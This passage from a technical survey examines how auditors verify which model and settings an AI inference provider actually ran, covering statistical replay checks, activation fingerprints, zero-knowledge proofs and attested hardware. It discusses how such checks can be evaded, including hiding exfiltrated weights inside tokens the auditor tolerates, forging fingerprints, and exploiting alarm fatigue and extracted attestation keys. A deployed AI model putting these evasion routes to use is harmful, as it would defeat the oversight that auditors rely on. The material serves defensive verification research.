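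Their main result is an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens. That figure covers every alarm limit, including ones that would flag many honest operators. The table gives a stricter AUC, covering only limits with under 1% false alarms, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

| Tokens compared | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
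|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

A customer could catch a provider secretly using 4-bit weights after about a thousand tokens, but wouldn't notice a slightly higher temperature even after ten thousand. When the auditor used the same type of chip and engine as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault, including the temperature change.

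The result also depends on which setups the auditor accepts as honest. For this model, the average score was 0.06 when Hugging Face's software ran the unaltered model and 0.05 when vLLM ran it with 4-bit weights. An auditor who accepted the Hugging Face setup would have had trouble rejecting the 4-bit one based on these scores. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face setup from their main results for this model because they considered the difference too large to treat as harmless noise. That is reasonable, but another auditor could choose to accept it.

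Average scores can miss rare faults. In one test, the software picked at random between the model's two most likely tokens, ignoring their probabilities, for 1% of tokens. The average score missed this fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score based only on the most extreme 0.01% of values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Auditors would therefore want to run several detectors at once, but this raises the overall false-alarm rate. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 4.9% of honest batches.

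Token-DiFR needs much less standardisation than exact replay, but the auditor must still know the seed and exactly how the operator's software uses it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models adopt a common sampling procedure, which typically takes only a few dozen lines of code. Audits at temperature zero don't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the correct model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. The auditor also needs the weights, so customers can't use the method on closed models. The tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

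### Fingerprints of internal values

A compressed model usually picks the same token as the original, so an auditor can learn little from a token about the calculation behind it. The model's internal values are more informative but take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to a short fingerprint. This fingerprint lets the auditor measure how far apart two sets of values are, which an ordinary hash does not.

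After every 32 tokens, the operator takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It encodes them in 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for all the values. The auditor recomputes the values and compares their exponents (which give a number's rough size) and their remaining digits. The run fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much among values whose exponents match.

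With these limits, Ong and colleagues correctly classified every run in tests covering A100 and RTX 4090 chips, three versions of the attention code, four models and three altered prompts. But they chose the limits after examining the errors in the same experiments, so this perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than the same result on new data would be. The tests of different chips used 400 prompts on each of three models. If a comparison covered 1,200 replies without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.25% (at 95% confidence), or about eight false alarms in an audit of 3,200 checks.

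Activation-DiFR, a companion method to Token-DiFR, compresses the model's internal values into a few numbers using a random projection that the operator and auditor share. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights with a strict AUC of 0.985 from two tokens, and an 8-bit KV cache with a strict AUC of 0.998 from 16 tokens. When the operator used an A100 and the auditor an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

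Both fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. An operator could generate the reply with a cheaper model, then run the expensive model over it once to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that operators would have no incentive to do this, because they must still run the correct model. But they also estimate that processing a finished text can be several times cheaper than generating it, so some incentive remains. Combining fingerprints with Token-DiFR would detect this substitution.

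*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC, in a project that trained a reasoning model on answers generated by untrusted computers. Validators checked the answers with TOPLOC and ran separate checks on the sampling and the data. They could check an answer up to 100 times as fast as it was generated. The project rewarded valid work and penalised invalid work, without revealing in advance which answers the validators would check.

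### Setting the limit

TOPLOC's published results show what happens when an auditor moves the limit. Ong and colleagues report the highest number of mismatched exponents for each of 18 honest pairings of chips or attention code, and the lowest number for each altered prompt. From these figures, one can work out how other limits would have performed:

| Mismatched exponents allowed | Honest pairings with at least one false alarm | Altered prompts that could pass this test |
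|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 of 18 | None |
| 20 | 2 of 18 | None |
| 38 (the published limit) | None | None |
| 70 | None | An instruction to praise tacos |
| 80 | None | The taco instruction, and one to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty |

A limit of 38 mismatches works well because the worst honest run had 28 and the mildest alteration had 67. But other changes could cause between zero and 38 mismatches. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to a prompt are much harder to detect, and that the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations is small. If an alteration typically caused 25 mismatches, the auditor could catch it only by also flagging some honest operators.

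Checking more tokens helps when a deviation shifts the average, as the results for the 8-bit cache show, but not when an honest operator could have produced the same output. For example, if rounding makes either "Queens" or "New" acceptable at some position, the auditor can't object to either, even if the operator chose between them for its own reasons.

### How much can hide inside the tolerance

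An attacker who has compromised the operator's server could use that freedom to hide stolen data, such as the model's weights, in ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg and colleagues, estimates how much could leak this way. If the auditor would accept any of A tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ A bits. Summing this over all positions gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever method the attacker uses.

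Suppose a strict auditor accepts either of two tokens at 2 of every 100 positions, and only one token at the rest. Rinberg and colleagues use roughly these proportions in their estimates. A server could hide one bit at each of the two positions, so 100 tokens can carry at most 2 hidden bits. A more tolerant auditor might accept any of two tokens at 20 positions and any of four at another 5, which allows 20 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 30 bits. With no check, the limit is about 16 bits per token, or 1,600 bits. The tolerant auditor would raise fewer false alarms but allow 15 times as much hidden data as the strict one, though still less than 2% of what an unchecked server could send.

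In tests with 500 prompts, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the limit on data theft for Qwen3-30B-A3B to under 0.5% of the unchecked amount. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Their summary gives the false-alarm rate as below 1%, but their list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. This rate applies to each token. If flags occur independently, an honest reply of 500 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one flagged token at a 1% rate, compared with about a 5% chance at 0.01%.

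The limit holds only if the logs are complete and the attacker can neither predict which replies the auditor will check nor control the random seeds. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest reducing the remaining freedom by having the engine choose among nearly tied tokens with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would move the system closer to a numerical specification, but would require modifying engines.

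Many users don't need to eliminate this freedom. A customer mainly wants to know that the provider isn't using a cheaper model, and a deviation too small to measure over 10,000 tokens probably makes little difference to the service. At a few dollars per million tokens, a test of that length costs a few cents. A company trying to stop theft gains a lot if an attack takes months instead of a day, because its security team has more time to notice it. But an auditor needs something stricter if a few hidden messages could break a rule, or if a dishonest operator can forge results within the tolerance, as other researchers did with proof-of-learning.

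### Proving a computation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. For inference, the statement could be that a model whose weights have a given hash produces a given output from a given prompt. The operator publishes the hash beforehand and supplies a proof with the output. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method would suit closed models, whose weights the company would have to share for the other checks.

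The computation must be deterministic because the proof concerns an exact equation. Most proof systems work with whole numbers in a fixed range, so developers convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. The proof then covers the converted model, not the floating-point calculation that a GPU would normally perform. An honest operator that answered customers with the ordinary GPU version might be unable to produce a valid proof, because its output might not match the equation. In their comparison of methods, Ong and colleagues list zkLLM, a proof system for language models, as rejecting 100% of honest non-deterministic runs.

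Cryptographic proofs also take a long time to compute. *TOPLOC* and *DiFR* both cite zkLLM's figures of 986 and 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but *TOPLOC* describes the second figure as the time to check a proof, while *DiFR* describes it as the time to produce one. *DiFR*'s reading fits better with Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who say in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zkLLM can prove a pass through a model of this size in under 15 minutes. On that reading, zkLLM needs about 803 seconds of GPU time per proof, plus 986 seconds to create the cryptographic commitments.

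Both papers multiply these times by 2,000 and conclude that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days for one stage and 23 for the other. This assumes a separate proof for every token. Token-DiFR can check a whole reply with one pass through the model, and a proof of that pass might also cover the whole reply. The actual time could therefore be much shorter, though still far too long for everyday use.

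Among other systems, ZKML and zkTorch prove inference for general types of model, while VeriLoRA proves a fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on to the model. The systems did different work, so their reported times are not directly comparable.

| System | What it proved | Size of model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One inference | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkTorch | One token | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
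| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |

None of these systems has proved a complete training run of a large language model, which would involve millions of steps on a much larger model.

### The 2026 proposal for training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could be practical for large training runs if the auditor asked for proofs of only a few randomly chosen steps. Their June 2026 design works like this:

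1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes of the model's design, the training data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash some of the intermediate results from every layer at every step. Taps on the network hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step. The operator repeats it on its own GPUs to recover the full intermediate results.
4. A program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine checks these results against the earlier hashes. It then checks a random sample of the individual calculations and produces a proof.

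The program would have built-in routines for the floating-point formats that GPUs use, so the proof would cover the calculation that actually took place. The program would not have to repeat the whole step, which would save most of the computation. But the operator must get the same bits when it repeats the step, so determinism is the first change the design requires. The proofs would therefore need a deterministic software stack and could not replace one.

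Some of the proposal's figures come from small tests, while others are estimates for a system that nobody has built:

| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Making training deterministic, 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% extra | Reported test result |
| Hashing intermediate results with a trial kernel | 1.6–3.3% extra | Reported test result |
| Hashing with an optimised kernel | 0.5–1.5% extra | Projection |
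| Total for a 405-billion-weight model | About 2–10% extra | Projection |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projection |

The total is based on the assumption that determinism adds the same proportional overhead on a large cluster as on eight chips. This may be optimistic, because large runs often split each layer between several chips, and existing deterministic settings reduce the bandwidth of communication between those chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a special kernel to avoid this loss, but leave its overhead out of the total.

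They describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the estimate by Baker and colleagues, who calculated that zero-knowledge proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. But the two figures measure different things, because the new total includes the extra work during training but not the work of producing the proofs, and the auditor would receive proofs of only a few steps.

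The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for current systems. It also can't monitor traffic between chips in the same machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems, so their paper is better read as a research plan than as evidence that such proofs work at scale.

### What a mismatch means

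Whichever method detects a problem, the auditor has to work out whether fraud, a hardware fault or a bug caused it. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, sending each 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which the company advertised. The other three companies' answers diverged more.

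Two of these three, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for turning a conversation into text for the model. This probably explained much of the difference, though Karvonen and colleagues did not separate it from other possible causes. They caution that a high score shows that a provider's set-up differs from the reference, not necessarily that its answers are worse. An auditor relying on the scores alone might have accused the two companies of secretly compressing their models.

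Collecting more data would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces only false alarms caused by chance. A different template affects every reply, so more data only makes the auditor more certain that something is different.

When fraud is rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 operators, one of which is cheating. If the test catches 99% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest operators, it will flag about ten honest operators along with the dishonest one, so more than 90% of its alarms will be false. After investigating a few dozen alarms and finding only outdated templates and faulty memory, the auditor's staff may start dismissing them without looking closely, and an operator could wait until then to cheat.

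Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not proof of wrongdoing. They suggest that a company respond in stages. It could first limit how much a suspicious account or machine can send, then isolate the machine, examine its logs and code, and talk to the users involved. It would launch a full security response only if several systems raised related alarms. This is sensible within a company, which can inspect its own machines, but rival governments would have to agree on such access in advance.

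Exact replay addresses part of this problem. With the same chip, software and inputs, honest runs match in every bit, so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a difference is small enough to be rounding error. Karvonen and colleagues agree that this makes checking simple, but expect statistical methods to remain necessary because real services use many chips and engines. Exact replay also requires a record of the text that reached the model, which would have revealed the outdated templates immediately.

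A mismatch can still have several causes. Repeating the replay on other machines can rule out a fault on the auditor's side, but not a temporary fault in the original run. The auditor might check whether mismatches occur mainly where they would benefit the operator, since random faults shouldn't follow that pattern, but this requires many mismatches and some judgement.

Even when every bit matches, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a computation followed rules about its purpose. Suppose the records show that a model answered 10,000 questions about finding security flaws in software. The answers could be for a safety test, a service for companies that want to protect their systems, preparation for an attack or training another model. The computation could be identical in all four cases. If the operator also keeps records of its training runs, the auditor can search them for the same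 answers to test whether they were used for training. To distinguish between the other three purposes, the auditor would have to find out who asked for the work and what they did with the results.

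## Deployed systems that prove which software ran

A server can prove which software it has loaded before a customer sends it any data, whereas a replay checks a computation after it has finished. Apple introduced a service that does this in 2024, and cloud companies sell the underlying hardware features as "confidential computing". Most buyers want to hide their text or their model's weights from whoever runs the machines. The same tools provide only part of what an auditor wants, which is a true and complete account of what the machines did.

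### From source code to a running server

Suppose an operator wants to prove to outsiders what software one inference server runs. The proof has several steps, and each leaves something to trust:

| Step | What it proves | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The image comes from this source code | The source code and the compilers |
| Bill of materials | Nothing by itself; it lists the components | The tool that made the list |
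| Signatures on software and weights | Who issued the files, and that nobody has changed them since | The signer's judgement and its protection of the key |
| Measured boot | Which files the machine loaded at start-up | The chip and the first code it runs |
| Attestation of processor and GPU | Genuine hardware reported these measurements | The chipmakers and their signing keys |
| Public log of approved images | Everyone sees the same list | The people who inspect the images |
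| Client that refuses unlisted images | The customer's text goes only to listed software | The client's own software and rules |

A reproducible build usually has to cover three stages: compiling source code into a program, packing the program into a container with the libraries it needs, and turning the container into an image that a TEE can load. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on how to design such a server, recommends that one party publish the image and the others build their own copies, compare them with the published one and discard them. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or adopt an image that a third party has already checked. The build tools can also be compromised. The white paper cites a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX, an early type of TEE, that showed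 a build process fetching its tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

The image doesn't necessarily identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the TEE to be a generic loader that can run many models without changes, so two servers with the same software hash could be running different weights. The auditor therefore needs a separate measurement or signature for the weights.

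When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The hardware keeps a running value R, which software can extend but not overwrite:

R(new) = H(R(old), H(next component)),

where H is the hash function. If the operator changes the boot loader, the operating system or the serving program, R will be different, and no later component can restore the expected value. The processor then signs R, and the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings.

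Early TEEs had little memory and ran only specially written programs. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. But the protected area now includes the operating system and everything else in the virtual machine, and a flaw in any part could expose the data.

A dishonest operator might show the customer a genuine report from one machine and then send the data to another. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source prototype for Intel processors and NVIDIA's H100, prevents this by tying the encryption key to the report:

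1. At start-up, the server creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
2. It places the public key in a field of the processor's report that Intel reserves for such data.
3. Intel's verification service checks the reports from the processor and the GPU and signs a single token. The token contains a hash of the public key combined with a fresh random number.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the measurements with its own rules and recalculates the hash. It encrypts the request only if all three checks succeed.

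The strength of this check depends on the rules in the last step. The prototype accepts processors with the status "OutOfDate", which lack current security fixes. The description of the prototype's client mentions a check of the firmware hash but no specific check of the operating system or the serving program, although *OpenPcc*'s security analysis relies on the client checking those too.

The server and customer share a secret session key, so the customer can verify that the answer came from the attested server. An auditor can't rely on this, because the customer holds the same key and could have made up the answer. To convince a third party, the server would have to sign each answer with a private key whose matching public key appears in its attestation. The signature should also cover the request, the weights and the run record, so that the operator can't later attach the answer to different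 ones.

### Apple's phones and NVIDIA's key broker

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests too demanding for a phone, and the customer's device enforces the list of approved software. *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log that Apple can add to but can't alter undetected. The log holds the hashes of all the code on PCC servers. The device encrypts each request for a small group of servers whose attested hashes match an entry in the log, so a server with unlisted software can't decrypt it.

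Apple built the original servers around its own chips and a cut-down version of its phone and computer operating systems. It left out remote shells, which administrators use to log in to a machine, and general-purpose logging. Only code Apple has signed can run, and the server can't create new code after it starts. This rule would suit an auditor, but it conflicts with common AI software such as PyTorch's compiler, which often generates kernels while a program is running. An operator would have to generate them all in advance and include them in the image.

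Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders download the images, check that the log is consistent and run a release on a Mac. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image after adding it to the log, so phones may use software for weeks before independent researchers can examine it. Researchers can confirm which program is running and study it, but they can't rebuild it from source because Apple publishes only part of the code.

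In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. The models on these servers draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, phones still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. It requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak data. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google open-sourced the software underneath the virtual machines so that others could inspect it.

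This is the most ambitious deployment so far, and it shows that a company can run attested inference on other companies' hardware for a mass market. But the evidence comes from the companies involved, and Apple said at launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design in which the model's owner withholds the decryption key until a server passes a check. The server stores the model encrypted. A program inside its virtual machine sends evidence from the processor and GPU to a key broker. The broker forwards the evidence to a verification service, which compares it with known good values. If the evidence passes, the broker releases the key into protected memory and the server can decrypt the model. A server that fails the check has only the encrypted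 weights, which it cannot use.

Security then depends heavily on who controls the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the broker runs in an ordinary cloud account, an intruder who takes over an administrator's login could change the rules and decrypt the weights elsewhere. Running the broker inside a TEE avoids this but is harder to engineer. They also warn that if the broker still accepts an old image with a known flaw, an attacker can load that image, pass attestation and exploit the flaw.

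An old image may, however, be the only one that lets an auditor reproduce last year's results bit for bit. One solution is to remove old images from the list for live services but keep them on a second list for replay machines with no outside connection.

### Who else has deployed this

Anthropic has published a design, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but has not announced a service based on it. The paper is presented as collaborative research and contains no deployment or speed measurements. It also does not cover training or the security of links between chips, both of which matter to an auditor of large models.

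*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. This is one writer's judgement, and it implies that neither company had launched one when the essay appeared.

*OpenPcc* grades several designs on how much outsiders can verify. Apple's original service, which uses its own chips, gets half marks for reproducible builds and none for separating the operator from the company that vouches for the hardware. The grades don't cover Apple's version with several vendors. Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service on Google's own chips, and Anthropic's design get no marks for reproducible builds because neither company has published the programs or their source. The grades aren't entirely reliable. The text criticises Google, like Apple, for vouching for its own hardware,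 yet the table gives Google full marks for separation. The text also credits all three companies with attestation, but the table gives Anthropic's design no marks for it. *OpenPcc* gives its own system full marks in every category.

### The effect on speed and on replay

Published slowdowns from confidential computing range from under 1% to almost 40%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight B200 chips in one machine with protection on and off, keeping the models and disks the same. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) cover the older H100 chip. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) also covers the H100 and describes an unaudited prototype.

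| Source | Chip and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software, a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, SGLang as shipped, no CUDA graphs | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.7% and 21.1% lower throughput |
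| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | About 4–8% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100, Llama-3 8B | Median of 6.7% longer wait for the first token |
| Hazy Research | H100, a model with about 32 billion weights, 8,000-token inputs | Under 1% extra latency |

Much of the difference comes from how often the processor sends work to the GPU. Each kernel launch took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the two chips encrypt the commands that pass between them. Asad and Grunseid's small test program launched about 181 kernels per token step, and protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The extra launch time accounts for about 2.2 of the additional 3.7 milliseconds. When they recorded the sequence as a CUDA graph, which the processor can submit with a single command, the step took 4% longer than without protection.

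When several GPUs are used, encrypting the traffic between them adds a second delay. This delay accounts for nearly all the slowdown in training, where GPUs constantly exchange gradients.

Attestation adds little overhead. In OpenPcc's prototype it took about two seconds, but the client can reuse the result for up to five minutes. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes another system for Intel and NVIDIA hardware, reports that its attestation layer did not slow inference any more than the confidential virtual machine already had. The tuned B200 results suggest that speed is no longer a strong objection to attested inference, though an operator who relies on default settings could lose a third of its throughput.

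Turning confidential mode on or off between a run and its replay may change the output bits. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timing on the GPU in this mode so that attackers can't use it to infer secrets. Software that picks the fastest kernel by timing the candidates may then choose a different one. NVIDIA also blocks a feature that sends the same data to several GPUs at once, so some kernels that combine results across GPUs must use another method. Either change could alter the order in which numbers are added. Nobody appears to have tested whether the output bits do change, so a run record should state whether confidential mode was on.

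The same mode prevents NVIDIA's profiler from tracing kernels. Qi and colleagues' experience with PyTorch suggests that an auditor needs to know which kernels ran, and that information would have to come from the inference engine.

### What the standards record

Four groups of standards cover parts of this chain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) describes how a build service can sign a statement about which source code it used and how it built a program. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials that now include fields for AI models and datasets. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has published an architecture for remote attestation called RATS. RATS separates the machine that produces evidence, the service that checks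 it and the party that acts on the result. NVIDIA's reference design follows this division.

| Standard | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA | The source, builder and build process of a program | Whether the source is safe; whether a server ran the program |
| OpenSSF model signing | Hashes of the model's files and the signer's identity | How the developer trained the model; whether a server loaded it |
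| CycloneDX and SPDX | Components, versions, licences and some hashes | What happened during a particular run |
| IETF remote attestation | Roles and messages for checking a machine's state | Which measurements the checker should accept |

The standards complement one another, and an operator could link them by using the same hash in the build statement, the bill of materials, the signature and the attestation. If any hash differs, the auditor knows where the link has broken.

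*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) argues that CycloneDX and SPDX don't connect AI components firmly enough. Both formats can list a dataset and a set of weights, but neither proves that the weights came from that dataset. The paper proposes signing each dataset, program and set of weights and linking every result to its inputs, so that anyone can detect a later change. However, a developer could still sign a false link between a dataset and a model. Showing that the link is true would require replaying the training or using attested training software.

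Radanliev, Santos and colleagues tested a more detailed bill of materials in *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance*, published in January 2026. They designed the bill of materials for secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. They added fields to CycloneDX and wrote small programs to fill them in. The programs list the installed packages before a job, track which libraries and models it loads, search public databases for known security flaws, and hash the results.

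The test took place in a simulated facility and used a model that predicts cancer outcomes, built with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Radanliev and colleagues report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" over repeated runs, 96.2% precision in matching components to known flaws, and 63% less manual oversight than with conventional documentation.

These results suggest that software can keep much of the inventory automatically. They provide little evidence about large language models, because a decision-tree workload in containers has few of the batching and communication problems that make inference hard to repeat. A fidelity of 98.7% would also be too low for an audit that treats every mismatch as a possible violation.

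The added fields come closer to a run record than ordinary bills of materials do, but several entries that auditors need for bit-exact replay are still missing:

| Needed for bit-exact replay | In Radanliev and colleagues' added fields |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | Yes, as a hash |
| Exact software image | Yes, as a hash of the container |
| Number format of the weights | Yes |
| Chip model | Only whether the job used a CPU or GPU, though the wider framework has a hardware category |
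| Batch size at every step | A batch size for the job, not for each step |
| Kernels that ran | No |
| Division of the model among chips | No |
| State of the random number generator | No |
| Where the engine cut long prompts and what it took from its cache | No |

The missing entries mostly describe events during a run, while a bill of materials describes what the operator installed. It would be simpler for a bill of materials to describe the image once, and for a short, separate run record to refer to it by hash and add the batch sizes, random states and other details that change. Bills of materials can also be incomplete. Radanliev and colleagues cite research showing that different tools often produce different lists for the same software, so an auditor should identify the image by its attested hash, not by the list.

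### Known code can still do harm

Attestation identifies the code that a machine loaded but doesn't show that the code is safe. NVIDIA says that its architecture offers no protection against flaws in the application. If the approved serving program has a bug that leaks customers' text, every attestation will still be valid. Safronov and colleagues likewise note that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure" in their signed records.

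Someone therefore has to read the code. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* notes that customers would need full access to the source code to be sure how a program handles their data, which isn't always feasible when the code is proprietary. With NVIDIA's closed libraries, for example, an auditor can confirm that the server loaded a particular release of cuBLAS without knowing what that release does.

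The loaded code can also change its behaviour after start-up. The security company Trail of Bits has published attacks that modify AI software while it is running. One of them, described in its *PCC* (2024), swaps a model's weights as the program loads them, by abusing a common file format that can contain instructions as well as data. A hash of the serving program alone would not reveal this. Apple's design reduces the risk by protecting model files the same way as code and blocking anything unsigned from running. Operators of ordinary virtual machines would have to add such restrictions themselves.

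To protect users' privacy, PCC deletes each request after answering it, and Apple promises that even its own staff cannot see the text. The service proves which software handled the requests, but an auditor cannot replay the deleted requests.

An operator could combine the two aims by having the TEE encrypt each record so that only an approved replay program, running in another TEE, can decrypt it. EigenAI does something similar with its receipts. Customers would have to accept that their text is kept, encrypted, until the audit period ends, and Apple's rules forbid keeping it.

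Attested software could also help keep the record complete. If the approved program numbers every request and includes the hash of the previous record in each new one, the operator can't delete record 5,000 without leaving a visible gap. But the operator could still cut the power before the latest records leave the machine, since TEEs don't prevent an operator from stopping a workload. The numbering also covers only that machine, so auditors would still need network taps, power meters or inspections to find work on undeclared servers.

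### Physical attacks and rival states

All these proofs depend on keys inside the chips. In 2025, several academic teams attacked server TEEs by placing an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypted their memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, so the teams could recognise values or restore old ones. Some teams recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that a machine loaded particular software.

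Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the memory. This is consistent with the aim of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, which is to make it uneconomical or impractical, rather than impossible, for a machine's owner to access protected data. Intel does work on other threats. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes a collaboration with Google to strengthen TDX, Intel's technology for protecting virtual machines, which is meant to hold even if the software that manages those machines is compromised.

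A customer of a large cloud company may find this risk acceptable. The company has a reputation to protect, and its guards might catch an employee who tried to attach a device to a server. Apple also photographs the components of its servers at high resolution before sealing them, and it hides which customer a request came from, so an attacker who compromised one machine couldn't choose whose data to steal.

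An auditor is in a much worse position because the operator under audit controls the servers. The operator can take its time opening them, and it needs to extract only one valid key to produce false reports. A ledger of approved hardware, like Apple's, would stop it from inventing extra machines but wouldn't help if the key came from a machine on the list. Older chips such as the H100 have other weaknesses. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists the H100's own memory as unencrypted and the links between H100s as unprotected, whereas *OpenPcc*'s security analysis assumes that the chip's memory is encrypted.

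Rival states have another reason to object to attestation, even if nobody opens a server. A chipmaker that certifies the keys could in principle certify a false one, and its government might order it to. Apple's requirement for two independent vendors protects against a single dishonest or compromised company. But Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so a foreign government that feared US pressure on them would gain little from having two of them vouch for a machine. Attestation by one American and one Chinese chip might be more convincing if both had to agree and neither could leak the other's secrets, but no such system exists. Cankaya's design for rival governments avoids the issue by giving each side replay computers that it trusts.

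### What formal verification could cover

Formal verification can partly answer whether known code behaves correctly, which attestation leaves open. Engineers specify precisely what a program should do, then use software to check a mathematical proof that it does so for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Galois, a company that specialises in such proofs, mentions two well-known successes in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*: seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. It says that verified systems are nevertheless "still rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another".

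The best candidates in an AI server are small components that rarely change and that everything else depends on. They include the start-up code that takes the measurements, the hypervisor, the program that hashes and numbers the records, and the client that decides whether to accept a server. Baker and colleagues' plan for securing the full stack also favours small, heavily checked software at the lowest layers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* takes a similar approach to data centres meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It would keep features to a minimum, use formal methods for the most critical parts, and allow data to flow in only one direction at certain points. RAND acknowledges that fixed software and limited connections would restrict what operators could do.

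The inference engine is much harder to verify formally. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of practitioners in industry and universities, found that proofs require a high level of expertise and that maintaining them is an underexplored obstacle. When a program changes, its proof may have to change too. Inference engines gain new features and kernels all the time, so a proof of the whole engine could be out of date before anyone finished it.

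It might be worth the effort to prove something narrower, that a kernel always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This would give stronger assurance than the tests of batch invariance described earlier, which cover only certain models and loads. The proof would need a precise statement of the required order, which a numerical specification would supply, along with the kernel's source code and an accurate description of how the chip's matrix units add. Only NVIDIA can easily provide the source code for its closed libraries, and outsiders have had to work out by experiment how its matrix units add.

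## Incidents and vulnerability reports from AI software stacks

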